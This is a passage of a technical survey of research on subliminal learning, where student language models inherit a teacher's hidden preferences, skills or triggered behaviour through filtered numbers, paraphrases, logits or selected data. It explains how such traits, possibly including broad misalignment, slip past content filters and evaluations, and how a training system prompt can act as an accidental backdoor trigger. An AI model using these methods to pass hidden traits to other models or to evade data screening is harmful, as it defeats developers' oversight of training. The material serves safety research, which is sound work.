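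Divergence tokens are sparse, but according to Nief and colleagues, Schrodi's team found that the student no longer acquired the preference when its training ignored them. The earlier arithmetic treated a trait as a faint shift at every token. In these lists, the useful part of the shift seems to be concentrated at a minority of positions across thousands of answers. A filter that checks one list at a time still finds nothing to remove, because a 3 in place of a 7 is a valid digit.

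Finding where the signal lies doesn't explain why the student comes to prefer cats, because it could learn to write 3 in the right places without developing that preference.

### One direction in the activations

Blank and colleagues offer the most complete explanation so far. In a language model, each token has a vector of activations, the residual stream, to which every layer adds something. Blank and colleagues compare the average of this vector under different conditions. Let $x$ be a request for numbers and $h$ the residual stream at the marker that opens the model's answer. The teacher vector is the average change that the animal prompt makes in the untrained model:

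$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[h_{\text{ref}}(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h_{\text{ref}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\bigr]$$

The student vector is the average change that training makes when the prompt stays neutral:

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[h_{\text{student}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) - h_{\text{ref}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\bigr]$$

During training, the student's change turned steadily towards the teacher vector. The change in a student of a neutral teacher had a cosine of only about 0.1 with the same vector.

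Similarity between two vectors doesn't show that either causes the trait to transfer, so Blank and colleagues intervened on both. When they removed the teacher vector from the teacher's activations as it wrote numbers under the animal prompt, students acquired almost none of the trait. When they replaced the prompt with the vector, students acquired the trait from the resulting numbers. The vector is therefore close to necessary for the transfer and sufficient to produce a clear effect.

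For the student, they added its vector to the untrained model, which then named the animal much more often. To test necessity they replaced the student's activation along this direction with the untrained model's and left everything else alone:

$$h' = h_{\text{student}} + \bigl((h_{\text{ref}} - h_{\text{student}}) \cdot \hat v\bigr)\,\hat v$$

where $\hat v$ is the student vector scaled to length one. This removed over half of the trait, but not all of it. Blank and colleagues accept that a single direction doesn't account for everything the student learned.

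This view makes the owl result much less puzzling. Adding the owl direction makes a model talk about owls, and it also changes in some arbitrary way which digits the model writes. Filtering removes the mentions of owls but leaves the altered digits. The simplest way for a student with the same internal layout to reproduce those digits is to add the same direction to its own activations, which also gives it the preference for owls. A model with a different layout would need some other change to reproduce the digits, which would explain why the effect is largely confined to related models.

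Number sequences can also carry traits other than favourites. Blank and colleagues trained one student on numbers generated by a teacher with a pirate persona. When asked to describe its typical day in a few words, the student mentioned plundering, drinking and map-reading. Another student, whose teacher loved haiku, described a river in three short lines of verse.

Students also learned random directions, which correspond to no recognisable trait. Imitation therefore seems to copy whatever constant shift the teacher has, and a trait appears only if the shift happens to correspond to one. An experiment by Li and colleagues, in which students matched the teacher's hidden vector at only a few randomly chosen entries, is consistent with this. The preference weakened gradually as the number of entries fell, and largely disappeared only when a single entry was left. A direction that involves most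 of the entries would be partly present in almost any small set of them.

### Traits that do not pass

If traits pass from teacher to student as directions, those directions should predict which traits the student acquires. Blank and colleagues tested this with 16 animals on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each animal, they added the teacher vector to the untrained model and measured how often it named the animal. They separately trained a student on number sequences from a teacher that preferred that animal. Across the 16 animals, the rates at which the two models named the animal had a rank correlation of 0.752. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector never made the model name the animal, and none of the four students acquired the preference.

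In this case, distillation filters out traits that no constant shift in the activations can express, whether or not anyone wants them. More elaborate traits may often fail to transfer for this reason. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) could not use a prompted teacher's numbers to pass on a whole phrase such as "AI is superior to humans". Even for simple preferences, prompting the teacher produced meaningful transfer in only one of the four models they tried.

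Relying on this filter would be unwise. Although the peacock vector worked well, the student showed no preference for peacocks after two passes through the data, but it did after ten. A short test could therefore have cleared a dataset that would be harmful in a longer training run. Blank and colleagues also cite work that links a direction in the activations to the broad misalignment that fine-tuning on a narrow task can cause. If that is right, broad misalignment is the sort of trait that passes to a student most easily, and it is one of the traits developers would most like to filter out.

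*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) independently supports this. Zhao and Zhong took families of 30 traits, such as 30 colours, and measured how much each teacher's data raised the student's probability of giving each of the 30 answers. They then tested which measurements on the untrained model predicted the results. Across 12 settings, the effect of adding the prompt's vector had correlations of 0.35 to 0.81 with transfer, compared with −0.13 to 0.44 for two measures based on entangled tokens.

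Their results also show that the inheritance is imprecise. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald". In about 75 percent of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. An evaluator who tests only for the teacher's exact trait will therefore miss much of what the student inherited. Nief and colleagues similarly found that students of wolf-preferring teachers often named the wolverine.

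*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) fine-tuned 102 dog-loving teachers from Pythia-160M, a small model with no chat training. The strength of a teacher's own preference explained 74 percent of the variation in how the students ranked, and how well the teacher's vector could steer the model added only 0.3 percentage points. This result is compatible with the steering account, because all these teachers had the same trait in different strengths and more than half had vectors that worked almost perfectly, which left little for differences in steering to explain. Blank and colleagues compared different animals, with vectors that ranged from useless to very effective. Their result matters more for predicting whether a given trait will pass to a student.

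### LoRA, optimizers and the amount of data

Most of these students were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small addition to the model's weights, and Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of this method. With 10,000 examples, a preference for cats transferred most strongly at rank 8, and preferences for eagles, owls and wolves at rank 64. Transfer weakened at lower and higher ranks and vanished when training updated all the student's weights.

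Feng and colleagues traced the weakness at low ranks to the learning rate. Nief and colleagues had used the same rate at every rank, but low ranks need a much larger one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 addition named the cat 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student whose weights were all trained.

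That still looks like an effect of LoRA, but it disappears with more data. With 500,000 different examples, students at every tested rank acquired the preference strongly, as did the student with all its weights trained. Repeating examples was a poor substitute for adding new ones, since high-rank students trained 40 times on the same 10,000 examples ended up with a weaker preference than students trained twice on 25,800 examples.

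Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can fit a small dataset either by memorising it or by finding the simple change that accounts for all of it. In their account, a flexible student memorises the data, and a student too restricted to do so adopts the teacher's bias, much as people who could not remember 27 alien words used a rule instead. More examples have the same effect as restricting the student because each one makes memorising harder. In further tests, penalties that kept a rank-256 student close to its starting weights raised its transfer to about the level of an unpenalised rank-8 student.

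In these experiments, students inherited more of the unwanted trait when they were more tightly limited in how much they could change, although one might expect them to inherit less. The figures describe the best case for transfer, because Feng and colleagues excluded students whose writing had become incoherent and then reported each student at the learning rate that gave the strongest preference. An average run may transmit less.

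A similar dispute concerns the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, the usual choice for language models, first divides each gradient by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so that all weights move by comparable amounts. Blank and colleagues found that SGD did not transmit preferences. The gradient on a teacher's numbers has only a small component along the teacher vector, and a few LoRA weights with very large gradients outweigh it. Transfer returned when they froze the tenth of the weights with the smallest Adam scaling factors and scaled all the others equally, which supports this explanation.

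However, transmission does not always require Adam. Nief and colleagues got SGD to work about as well as a variant of Adam, though Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this. Feng and colleagues found that whether SGD works depends on the data. After the same 4,500 steps, a rank-8 student trained with SGD had acquired the preference from 100,000 different examples but not from 10,000 repeated ones. In Pythia-160M, Tang and colleagues got SGD to transmit a preference at least as strongly as Adam, with a learning rate several hundred times larger. When they trained all the model's weights on 10,000 examples, SGD transmitted the preference, while Adam failed at every learning rate they tried. That training also damaged the students' general language ability, so it isn't a realistic model of ordinary distillation.

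Neither LoRA nor Adam is necessary for transfer, but both make it much easier to obtain from a small dataset. Both are standard, so the fact that transfer is harder without them should not reassure developers much.

### Frequencies and sequences

A teacher's bias could show up in how often it writes each number or in the order it writes them. Cloud and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling numbers between GPT-4.1 nano's answers, which preserves each number's overall frequency. Transfer fell drastically. Schrodi and colleagues saw the same in Qwen and Gemma models. Both groups concluded that most of the signal lies in the sequence.

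Tang and colleagues got a different answer from Pythia. They counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers, then took answers from the unbiased model and replaced every number with an independent random draw from those counts. Nothing of the teacher remained except the frequencies. For dogs in Pythia-160M, students trained on the teacher's real answers gave "dog" an average probability of 0.730 on the test prompts, students trained on the synthetic ones 0.459, and control students 0.011. The share of transfer that survived was

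$$\frac{0.459 - 0.011}{0.730 - 0.011} \approx 0.62$$

Across four animals and three versions of the model, the share ranged from 40 to 92 percent. In four OLMo models with a billion weights, it was only 5 to 36 percent. Transfer depended on the particular numbers. When Tang and colleagues kept the shape of the distribution but reassigned its probabilities among numbers with the same digit count, transfer fell to near the control level in five of six comparisons.

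The high shares in Pythia should be read with caution because fine-tuning had taught these teachers to stop early. Their real answers contained barely more than one number on average, so they had almost no sequence information to lose, while the synthetic answers contained about ten numbers. When Tang and colleagues cut the synthetic answers for dogs to a single number, the share fell from 62 to 29 percent. For twelve other teachers, which wrote between 1.5 and 5 numbers per answer, frequencies alone preserved 11 percent of the transfer. These results are much closer to those of the shuffling experiments. Frequencies can carry a preference, but where a teacher writes proper sequences, most of the signal probably lies in how the numbers depend on what came before.

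Logit distillation can also transfer a trait. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues had students write ordinary text, discarded passages that mentioned animals, and trained the students to match a bear-loving teacher's ten most probable tokens at each position. The remaining text did not mention bears, but filtering text does not change the teacher's probabilities, and words related to bears appeared among its top ten tokens over a hundred times as often as among the original model's. Removing 43 tokens for animal names from the training signal sharply reduced the transfer but did not eliminate it.

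### Prompts that switch the preference on

Nief and colleagues' second criticism is that a student may show its new preference only under the system prompt used during training. Better tuning doesn't resolve this. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained "wolf" for students of wolf-loving teachers at LoRA rank 32.

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's default | Tested with no prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
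|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| None | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |
| ChatGPT prompt | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |

Both large values come from students tested with their training prompt. In the other cases, the training prompt makes little difference, so those values probably reflect how often the model names wolves under each test prompt anyway.

To find out why, Nief and colleagues switched the LoRA addition on and off at individual tokens. Switching it on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles, and switching it on everywhere except at that word removed the effect. When the system prompt was empty, the effect depended instead on the markers that structure every chat. Training had evidently tied the preference to tokens that appeared in every example. Some tokens carried the preference better than others. Replacing "Qwen"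 with "Claude" in the default prompt raised the highest rate for wolves from 50 to 76 percent, while a nonsense prompt had almost no effect.

Nief and colleagues read this as a sign of fragility, which it is for someone trying to smuggle a trait into a model. But it also makes the trait harder to detect, because the system prompt behaves like an accidental backdoor trigger. An evaluator who tests a student under a different prompt from the one in its training data may find nothing wrong.

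The choice of question can also mislead. Feng and colleagues report that many students answer "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, yet mention the teacher's animal when answering everyday questions. Such details may explain some of the disagreement about which models and animals are susceptible. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer in Llama 3.1, but Blank and colleagues did. Nief and colleagues also saw none for dolphins in Qwen, while Feng and colleagues obtained it for dolphins.

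### Paraphrases

Few developers train models on random numbers, but many train them on text that another model has rewritten. Gisler and colleagues tested whether a model can pass on a preference through the wording of a text whose meaning is fixed. They gave GPT-4.1 nano a preference for a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1. They discarded paraphrases that scored 0.95 or lower or contained words connected with the animal, then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the rest.

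These students named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a teacher with no favourite, and eagles 11.1 points more often. The effects for elephants and wolves were only 2 to 3 points, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant. The preference for owls had transferred very well through numbers in the same model, so what transfers depends on the medium as well as the trait.

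Next, Gisler and colleagues had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase sentences that insulted dolphins, for example by calling them vicious bullies. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points, and in the matching experiment with eagles it rose by 12.8. A neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults had no significant effect, so frequent mention of the animals was not the cause. The teachers also rarely softened the insults. In a further check, 0.3 percent of the accepted paraphrases about dolphins and 0.1 percent of those about eagles weakened or reversed the criticism.

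The student therefore acquired the trait from text that was hostile to it. However, no people checked the paraphrases, so both judging models may have missed a slight slant. Training a student to paraphrase also does little to make it adopt the opinions in the text, as the neutral teacher's students show, so hostile content might counteract the trait more if the task were to express opinions. Blank and colleagues have since passed on a preference for tigers through paraphrases in Llama 3.1, where a single direction in the activations again accounted for most of the effect.

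## Teachers and students with different origins

Cloud and colleagues saw preferences pass from teacher to student through numbers only when both came from the same base model or from models that behaved alike. If that always held, a developer could avoid hidden traits by taking the student from another model family. Several groups have since tested whether it holds, and the early results looked reassuring.

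### Tests that found nothing

Camila Blank and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trained Qwen students on number sequences from OLMo teachers that favoured a particular animal, and OLMo students on Qwen's sequences. The table shows how often each model named the animal as its favourite. Each figure is based on 5,000 answers.

| Animal | Qwen before training | Qwen student of OLMo | OLMo before training | OLMo student of Qwen |
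|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Dog | 10.1% | 5.2% | 11.9% | 13.2% |
| Tiger | 8.4% | 2.6% | 11.3% | 6.2% |

A teacher's preference for cats did not transfer to students of a different size in the same model family. Training on numbers generated by the teacher, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights, raised the rate of cat answers by 65.7 percentage points in a student of the same model. In Qwen2.5 students with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 14 billion weights, the change ranged from a fall of 3.7 points to a rise of 0.7.

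Blank and colleagues attribute this to how a trait's direction alters the digits, which they expect to be specific to each model. They tested this without training any students, by adding OLMo's own trait directions to OLMo and measuring how well it then predicted the numbers generated by a Qwen teacher with the same trait. Adding the directions made its predictions worse. The directions did improve predictions between two variants of OLMo 3, one tuned to follow instructions and the other to reason at length, though less for numbers than for ordinary text.

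One weakness of these tests is that they compare trained students with untrained models. In three of the six comparisons, the student named the animal far less often than before training. Training on numbers apparently makes students name some animals less often, whichever teacher generated the numbers, and that decline could hide a small increase caused by the teacher. The right comparison is with a student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

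### Changing one thing at a time

Tang and colleagues used such controls and trained tens of thousands of students. Most were versions of Pythia-160M, whose makers released several variants so that researchers could study the effects of initialization and the order of the training text.

Three of the variants should have differed from the original only in their starting weights, but their weights matched the original's exactly from the first training step, as if someone had reset them. Tang and colleagues therefore retrained two models from new starting weights. They also retrained the original from its own starting weights on the same text in the same order. Different hardware adds up numbers in a different order, and the small rounding differences accumulate over 143,000 steps. Transfer between one such copy and the original was only about as strong as between models that shared starting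 weights but were trained on the text in a different order, so training two models by the same recipe does not make them equivalent for subliminal learning.

For each pair of base models, Tang and colleagues usually made ten teachers with the same favourite animal and trained students on 10,000 number sequences from each. They repeated this under 30 to 56 combinations of training settings, each time also training a control student on numbers the teacher's base model generated before it acquired the preference.

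An average over all these students could hide an effect that appears in only a few. Tang and colleagues therefore counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than every control for the same pair of base models, including controls trained under other settings. If the teacher's preference had no effect and all settings were equivalent, a student would rank above 30 controls with probability 1/31, or about 3 percent.

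Settings are not equivalent in practice, so Tang and colleagues worked out the effect of chance by reshuffling. Within each combination of settings, they picked one of the runs at random, called it the control, and counted again. They did this 20,000 times. When teacher and student differed in both initialization and data order, 5,010 of 26,879 students beat every control. In 95 percent of the reshuffles the count was 586 or lower, and none of the reshuffles reached the real count. The same was true of every row in this table:

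| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Their median gain (points) | Their 95th percentile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86.1 |
| Pythia, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 34.9 |
| Pythia, different initialization | 16% | 1.9 | 8.0 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 9.4 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 30.2 |
| OLMo, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 | 5.5 |
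| OLMo, different initialization | 48% | 3.4 | 8.1 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| Pythia, different size | 18% | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 7.6 |

So a preference can pass through numbers even if the teacher and student differ in initialization, data order, training corpus, size or architecture. This doesn't contradict the one-step proof, which covers only students that share the teacher's starting weights.

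The medians overstate the typical effect because they leave out every student that failed to beat all the controls. Where initialization and data order both differ, only 19 percent of students beat them, and the median gain among those students was 0.8 points. Only about 9 students in 100 beat the controls and gained more than that, and a median over all the students would probably be close to zero. Where teacher and student share a base model, nearly every student beat the controls, so the median of 35.3 points is close to the typical gain. The gap between the two kinds of student is therefore wider than the medians suggest.

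The rows are also hard to compare with one another because they don't all cover the same animals. The 2.5-point gain between Pythia and OLMo is for dogs alone, while the 0.8-point gain between two Pythia models with different initialization and data order pools dogs, cats, lions and pigs. For dogs alone, the two Pythia models had a median gain of 5.6 points, with 14 percent of students qualifying. The gain for dogs was therefore less than half as large when the student had a different architecture, which here also meant a different size and corpus.

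Even so, some of the gains were large. The untrained Pythia-160M models gave these animals probabilities of roughly 0.1 to 1.2 percent, so a gain of 0.8 points can double a model's preference. One student whose initialization and data order both differed from its teacher's gained 61 points. The largest gains in Pythia tended to come after long training that also damaged the students' general language ability. But in OLMo, students still picked up their teachers' preferences even though the training barely affected their language ability.

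The effect of a shared initialization depends on the model family. In Pythia, it raised the average gain for dogs by about 7 points compared with models that shared neither initialization nor data order. Sharing only the data order made no detectable difference for dogs. In OLMo, models trained on different corpora passed on the preference about equally well whether or not they started from the same weights.

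So few students are affected that a test of three animals under one set of training conditions could easily miss the effect. Training on more data may also help reveal it. Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen teacher, a hundred times as many as in most such experiments. Llama named the cat in none of 1,000 answers before training and in a few percent afterwards. A Qwen student trained with the same data and settings named the cat in 57 to 80 percent. These are single runs, but smaller runs with 200,000 sequences and two seeds showed the same gap.

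### Good teachers that are poor students

Passing on a preference and picking one up are separate abilities. Tang and colleagues showed this with 13 checkpoints of Pythia-160M, which are copies of the model saved during pretraining, here between steps 75,000 and 143,000. They distilled each one into all 13, for 169 combinations. The checkpoint from step 85,000 was a better teacher than student. The numbers it generated produced a stronger preference in later checkpoints than in a fresh copy of itself.

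A simple formula describes most of the pattern. If $M_{ts}$ is the gain when checkpoint $t$ teaches checkpoint $s$, then

$$M_{ts} \approx a_t\, b_s$$

where $a_t$ measures how well $t$ transmits a preference and $b_s$ how readily $s$ acquires one. Across ten versions of Pythia-160M and four animals, the product accounted for 85 to 97 percent of the variation within each grid. A formula that added the two abilities instead did worse every time.

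Suppose that checkpoint A has $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.2$, while B has $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.8$. A gives itself a gain of $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$ but gives B a gain of $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$, while B gives A only $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.10$. Testing A's numbers on A would therefore underestimate their effect on B by a factor of four. Real checkpoints differ less than this, but the example shows that a dataset can have a larger effect on another student than on the teacher's own base model.

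With logit distillation, the contrast was greatest early in pretraining. Teachers made from a checkpoint at step 2,000 passed a preference for bears to students from later checkpoints. Teachers from later checkpoints had stronger preferences but passed on almost nothing to a student from step 2,000. This held in all 33 grids that Tang and colleagues ran from that step onwards. Evidently, a student can have too little training to pick up a preference from a teacher no more trained than itself.

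Transfer between separate models can be just as lopsided. One of the retrained Pythia models passed its preference for dogs strongly to the original and to another retrained copy, but acquired little from either. All three had the same starting weights and data order, so neither explains the asymmetry. Among the OLMo models, the one trained on a web corpus called C4 was a strong teacher for models trained on two other corpora, and the one trained on Dolma was a receptive student. These are too few models to conclude that training on C4 makes good teachers. The differences between sending and receiving were much smaller for cats, lions and pigs than for dogs.

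A student from the teacher's own base model is still nearly always the most susceptible to the teacher's numbers. Tang and colleagues compared Pythia students trained on the same teachers' numbers, and the same-model student led throughout training in 70 of 72 comparisons. In both exceptions, the teacher was the lopsided retrained model. The preference of the same-model students peaked early and then faded, while that of students from the other models kept growing and overtook it.

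### Matching the teacher's probabilities

On-policy logit distillation passed on preferences far more reliably, even though Tang and colleagues again excluded text that mentioned animals. In tests on ten versions of Pythia-160M, every student acquired more of the preference than its control, and students that shared a base model with their teacher had no consistent advantage.

They then tried models of different sizes and families. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs that combined Pythia with OLMo and Qwen2.5 with Qwen3. All four failures had Pythia-160M as the student and a teacher with at least a billion weights. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the student acquired a stronger preference from a teacher made from another model than from one made from its own base. In five of those 13 pairs, the other model's teacher had the weaker preference for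 bears, so the strength of the teacher's preference can't explain all 13 results.

The signal here is much less hidden than in a list of numbers, because a student from any family can directly copy the teacher's raised probability for "bear". The result is therefore weaker evidence against the protection that a different base model offers than it first seems.

The results of removing animal names from the training signal support this. Some of the preference still passed when teacher and student were both Pythia-160M, but almost none passed from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. Apparently the part of the signal about animals transferred easily between different models, while the less recognisable part again worked mainly when teacher and student were the same model.

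Tang and colleagues compared Pythia's and OLMo's probabilities only over the 50,277 tokens on which the two vocabularies agreed. A developer who picks a student with an incompatible vocabulary rules out this kind of distillation, which is the most reliable way for the trait to pass from teacher to student.

### Ordinary text between model families

Ordinary language can carry a trait between model families, because any model can read it. Andrew Draganov and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher a preference for the United Kingdom, Catholicism or Ronald Reagan and had it answer everyday instructions. They removed answers that referred to the preferred subject, first with fixed rules and then with another language model that had been told what to look for. The preference still passed to students from other families, an effect they call phantom transfer.

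The filter may have missed subtler references. Feng and colleagues listed words that suggest Catholicism without naming it, such as "grace", "reverence" and "discernment", and found them in about one in 200 of the released answers. A newer model given the original filtering instructions rejected about half of the sampled answers that contained a listed word and 2 percent of the rest. When they generated new answers and filtered them with the newer model, students with a rank-1 LoRA addition named Catholicism about half as often, and the reduction was larger at rank 256.

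These results come from one seed per setting, and half of the effect remained at rank 1, so leaked meaning may not explain everything. But it does explain why changing the base model helps so little here. "Reverence" has much the same associations in Gemma as in Llama, whereas a slight excess of some three-digit number may be associated with cats in one model and with nothing in particular in another. Arthur Conmy and Helena Casademunt have separately traced the transfer between model families to such faint cues in meaning.

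In *Beyond Owls* (2026), by contrast, a teacher that had learned to count letters answered everyday instructions that had nothing to do with counting. A student from the Nemotron family trained on those answers counted correctly 9.5 percent of the time, against 9.3 percent for a control. An answer about gardening can reveal that its writer is devout, but it is hard to see how it could reveal the writer's skill at counting letters. Text in a shared language therefore doesn't carry every property of its author to an unrelated student.

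A preference can even reach a student through text that no biased model wrote. Ishaq Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) start from an existing collection of questions, each with a preferred answer $r^+$ and a rejected one $r^-$. For a question $p$ and a system prompt $s$, such as one that expresses a love of owls, they score each pair by

$$w = \ln\frac{\pi(r^+ \mid p, s)}{\pi(r^- \mid p, s)} - \ln\frac{\pi(r^+ \mid p)}{\pi(r^- \mid p)}$$

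where $\pi$ is the probability that the teacher gives to an answer. If the owl prompt raises the odds in favour of the preferred answer from 2 to 1 to 3 to 1, the score is $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. Aden-Ali and colleagues keep the pairs with the highest scores and train a student to favour the preferred answers.

Feng and colleagues repeated this with a preference for owls, using one OLMo model as both teacher and student. They scored 1.55 million pairs from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, leaving out those that mentioned owls, and trained the student on 37,209 of them. The student acquired the preference. According to Tang and colleagues, Aden-Ali's team has shown that preferences also pass between model families in this way. The student doesn't imitate the teacher's outputs, so this isn't distillation in the usual sense. But many developers use one model to select training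 data for another, and checking who wrote the data would not reveal a bias in the selection.

### From numbers to pictures

A trait passed on through one kind of data can also affect how a student handles other kinds. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which reads both text and images, as teacher and student. The experiment shows what happens when a student becomes part of a larger system, but it doesn't test whether traits cross between model families, because the teacher and student share a base model.

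The image generator Qwen-Image uses this same Qwen model to interpret prompts. Amjith and colleagues trained students on 100,000 number sequences each, then put them in place of the original model without changing the rest of the generator. When the student's teacher preferred cats, the prompt "My favorite cute creature" produced cats 8.9 percentage points more often. A student whose teacher preferred owls raised the share of owls by 7.9 points for "A creature of the night." Some effects on other prompts were too small to distinguish clearly from zero. Preferences for colours, patterns and art styles hardly showed in the pictures.

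The students had nonetheless acquired those preferences in some form. When Amjith and colleagues showed them unrelated photographs, 53 of 56 students represented the pictures as slightly closer to the teacher's favourite subject, colour or style than the original model did. Much of this change came from a constant vector, as in the steering account of the owl experiments. Adding that vector to the original model shifted its image representations even more than the training had, and made the generator draw more cats. A uniform shift at every word can change the animal in a picture, which depends on the whole prompt, but doesn't affect the colour of a dress, which depends almost entirely on the representation of the word "dress".

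Students often picked up a subject from their teacher without the teacher's attitude toward it. Students of a teacher that hated cats named the cat as an animal they loved in 39 percent of answers, compared with 42 percent for students of a teacher that loved cats and 8 percent for the original model. The teacher's attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students chose as their favourite 65 percent of the time when their teacher loved it and 3 percent when their teacher hated it. A developer can't assume that a student that picks up a subject from its teacher will also share the teacher's opinion of it.

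### Choosing a different base model

If a developer trains a student on text sampled from the teacher and the trait leaves no readable trace in that text, choosing a student from another model family is a sensible precaution, because it makes transfer rarer and usually much weaker. The precaution can also require little extra training, because another pretrained model already has general abilities, unlike the fresh weights that kept Lee and colleagues' students from learning Korean.

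Using a student with a different base model from the teacher's does not replace testing the student. Nobody can yet predict from descriptions of two models whether one will transmit a preference to the other, and a teacher that has little effect on its own base model may have more on another. Changing the base also does not stop the student from learning a preference that a reader could in principle detect in the text. Most of the evidence on transmission through numbers comes from tests of favourite animals in models with at most about a billion weights. It is unknown whether changing the model family would weaken the transmission of a broader and more dangerous trait to the same degree.

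## New skills, benchmark knowledge and triggered behaviour

Most of the traits in the number experiments were preferences, and one sentence in a system prompt can give almost any model a preference. Skills, knowledge of a benchmark's answers, and behaviours that appear only on a cue are harder to produce, so developers have more reason to worry about them. Two studies from October 2026 tested whether distillation on unrelated data transfers these properties. *Beyond Owls*, by Jan Dubiński and colleagues, reports that skills and triggered behaviour can both transfer. Mansurov and colleagues report that benchmark knowledge transfers easily, but that triggered behaviour hardly transfers unless the student learns from logits.

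### An arbitrary function

Dubiński and colleagues wanted a skill that the student could not already have. They created a small neural network with 420 random weights, which turns four whole numbers between −50 and 50 into four others. They then fine-tuned a chat model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on 50,000 of the network's input-output pairs. In one pair, the input is −4, −16, −3, 25 and the output is 5, 6, −3, 3.

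They scored each of the four outputs by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{E}{V}$$

where $E$ is the average squared error of the model's answers and $V$ is the variance of the correct values, their average squared distance from their own mean. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always answers with the average scores 0. On 3,000 new inputs, the fine-tuned teacher scored 0.92. The best linear formula scored 0.27, so a model that does better than this must have learned something about how the function bends.

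The teacher next wrote 250,000 continuations of short word lists and 10,000 answers to everyday instructions. Dubiński and colleagues discarded any text that contained digits or words from the function task. They also removed digits and number words from the teacher's 32 most probable tokens at each position, then trained a fresh copy of the model to match the tokens that remained. This student scored 0.38. A control is hardly necessary, because the function did not exist before the experiment and no general improvement would help a model guess it.

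A second student, trained only on the sampled text, scored 0.00. But all its answers were four whole numbers separated by commas, a format the untrained model had produced only 3 times in 3,000. The text, which contained no digits, had passed on the task's format but nothing measurable of its content. More text might have helped, since text and logits push a student in the same direction on average, but the study gives a result for only one amount of text.

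The score of 0.38 is also the best of three. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other random networks:

| Random network | Linear formula | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| Second | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| Third | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.92 |

On average the students did about as well as the linear formula (0.28 against 0.27), but they had probably learned more than a linear approximation. Each network had one output that the linear formula captured poorly, and all three students beat the formula on that output. The experiment shows that a new skill can pass through unrelated text, but only a small amount passes, and that amount varies a lot from one function to the next.

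### Counting letters

Sampled text was enough to pass on a skill that the student already had in part. The task was to count how often a given letter occurs in a list of 11 to 13 words, with correct answers from 0 to 10. The untrained model was right 27.3 percent of the time, compared with 9.1 percent for guessing. A teacher fine-tuned on the task reached 97.6 percent and then answered 11,000 everyday instructions that had nothing to do with letters or spelling. A student trained on those answers counted correctly 44.1 percent of the time. A control student, trained on the untrained model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6 percent.

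The effect grew when Dubiński and colleagues restricted LoRA to the attention layers, the parts of the network that move information between tokens, in both teacher and student. The teacher then scored 95.2 percent and the student 59.8 percent. They describe the control only for the first set-up, so there is no exact control for the 59.8 percent, though it's hard to see how the restriction alone could add 32.5 points.

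Language models tend to undercount, but learning to guess higher probably doesn't explain all of the student's improvement. One of the study's system prompts for the untrained model included this fact about undercounting, yet none of the instructions raised its accuracy above 29.8 percent. Worked examples in the prompt made it less accurate. When the true count lay between 11 and 15, beyond anything in the teacher's training, the student was right 11.1 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for the untrained model. Guessing higher could explain some of that gain.

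### Whether one vector is enough

Blank and colleagues had explained inherited preferences by a single steering vector that the student copies from the teacher. To test whether this also explains inherited skills, Dubiński and colleagues borrowed a method from *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025). That study looked at cases where fine-tuning has surprisingly wide effects, such as a model that learns to pick risky options and afterwards describes itself as a risk-taker. In those cases, the LoRA addition contributed nearly the same direction whatever the text was about, and a single vector trained from scratch often worked as well.

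Adding a constant can make a model compute a function because later layers respond to the constant differently depending on the prompt. For example, suppose a unit outputs $\max(0, x)$, where $x$ depends on the prompt. Adding 1 to $x$ leaves the output at 0 if $x$ is −3, but raises it from 2 to 3 if $x$ is 2. Wang and colleagues found a vector that made a model take risks only when a trigger was present, even though they added the vector to every prompt. Their preliminary evidence suggests that the vector changed what the last token of the prompt attended to.

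For each skill, Dubiński and colleagues trained one vector directly on labelled examples of the task and added it in one layer, at the last token of the prompt. The table compares this vector with the better student.

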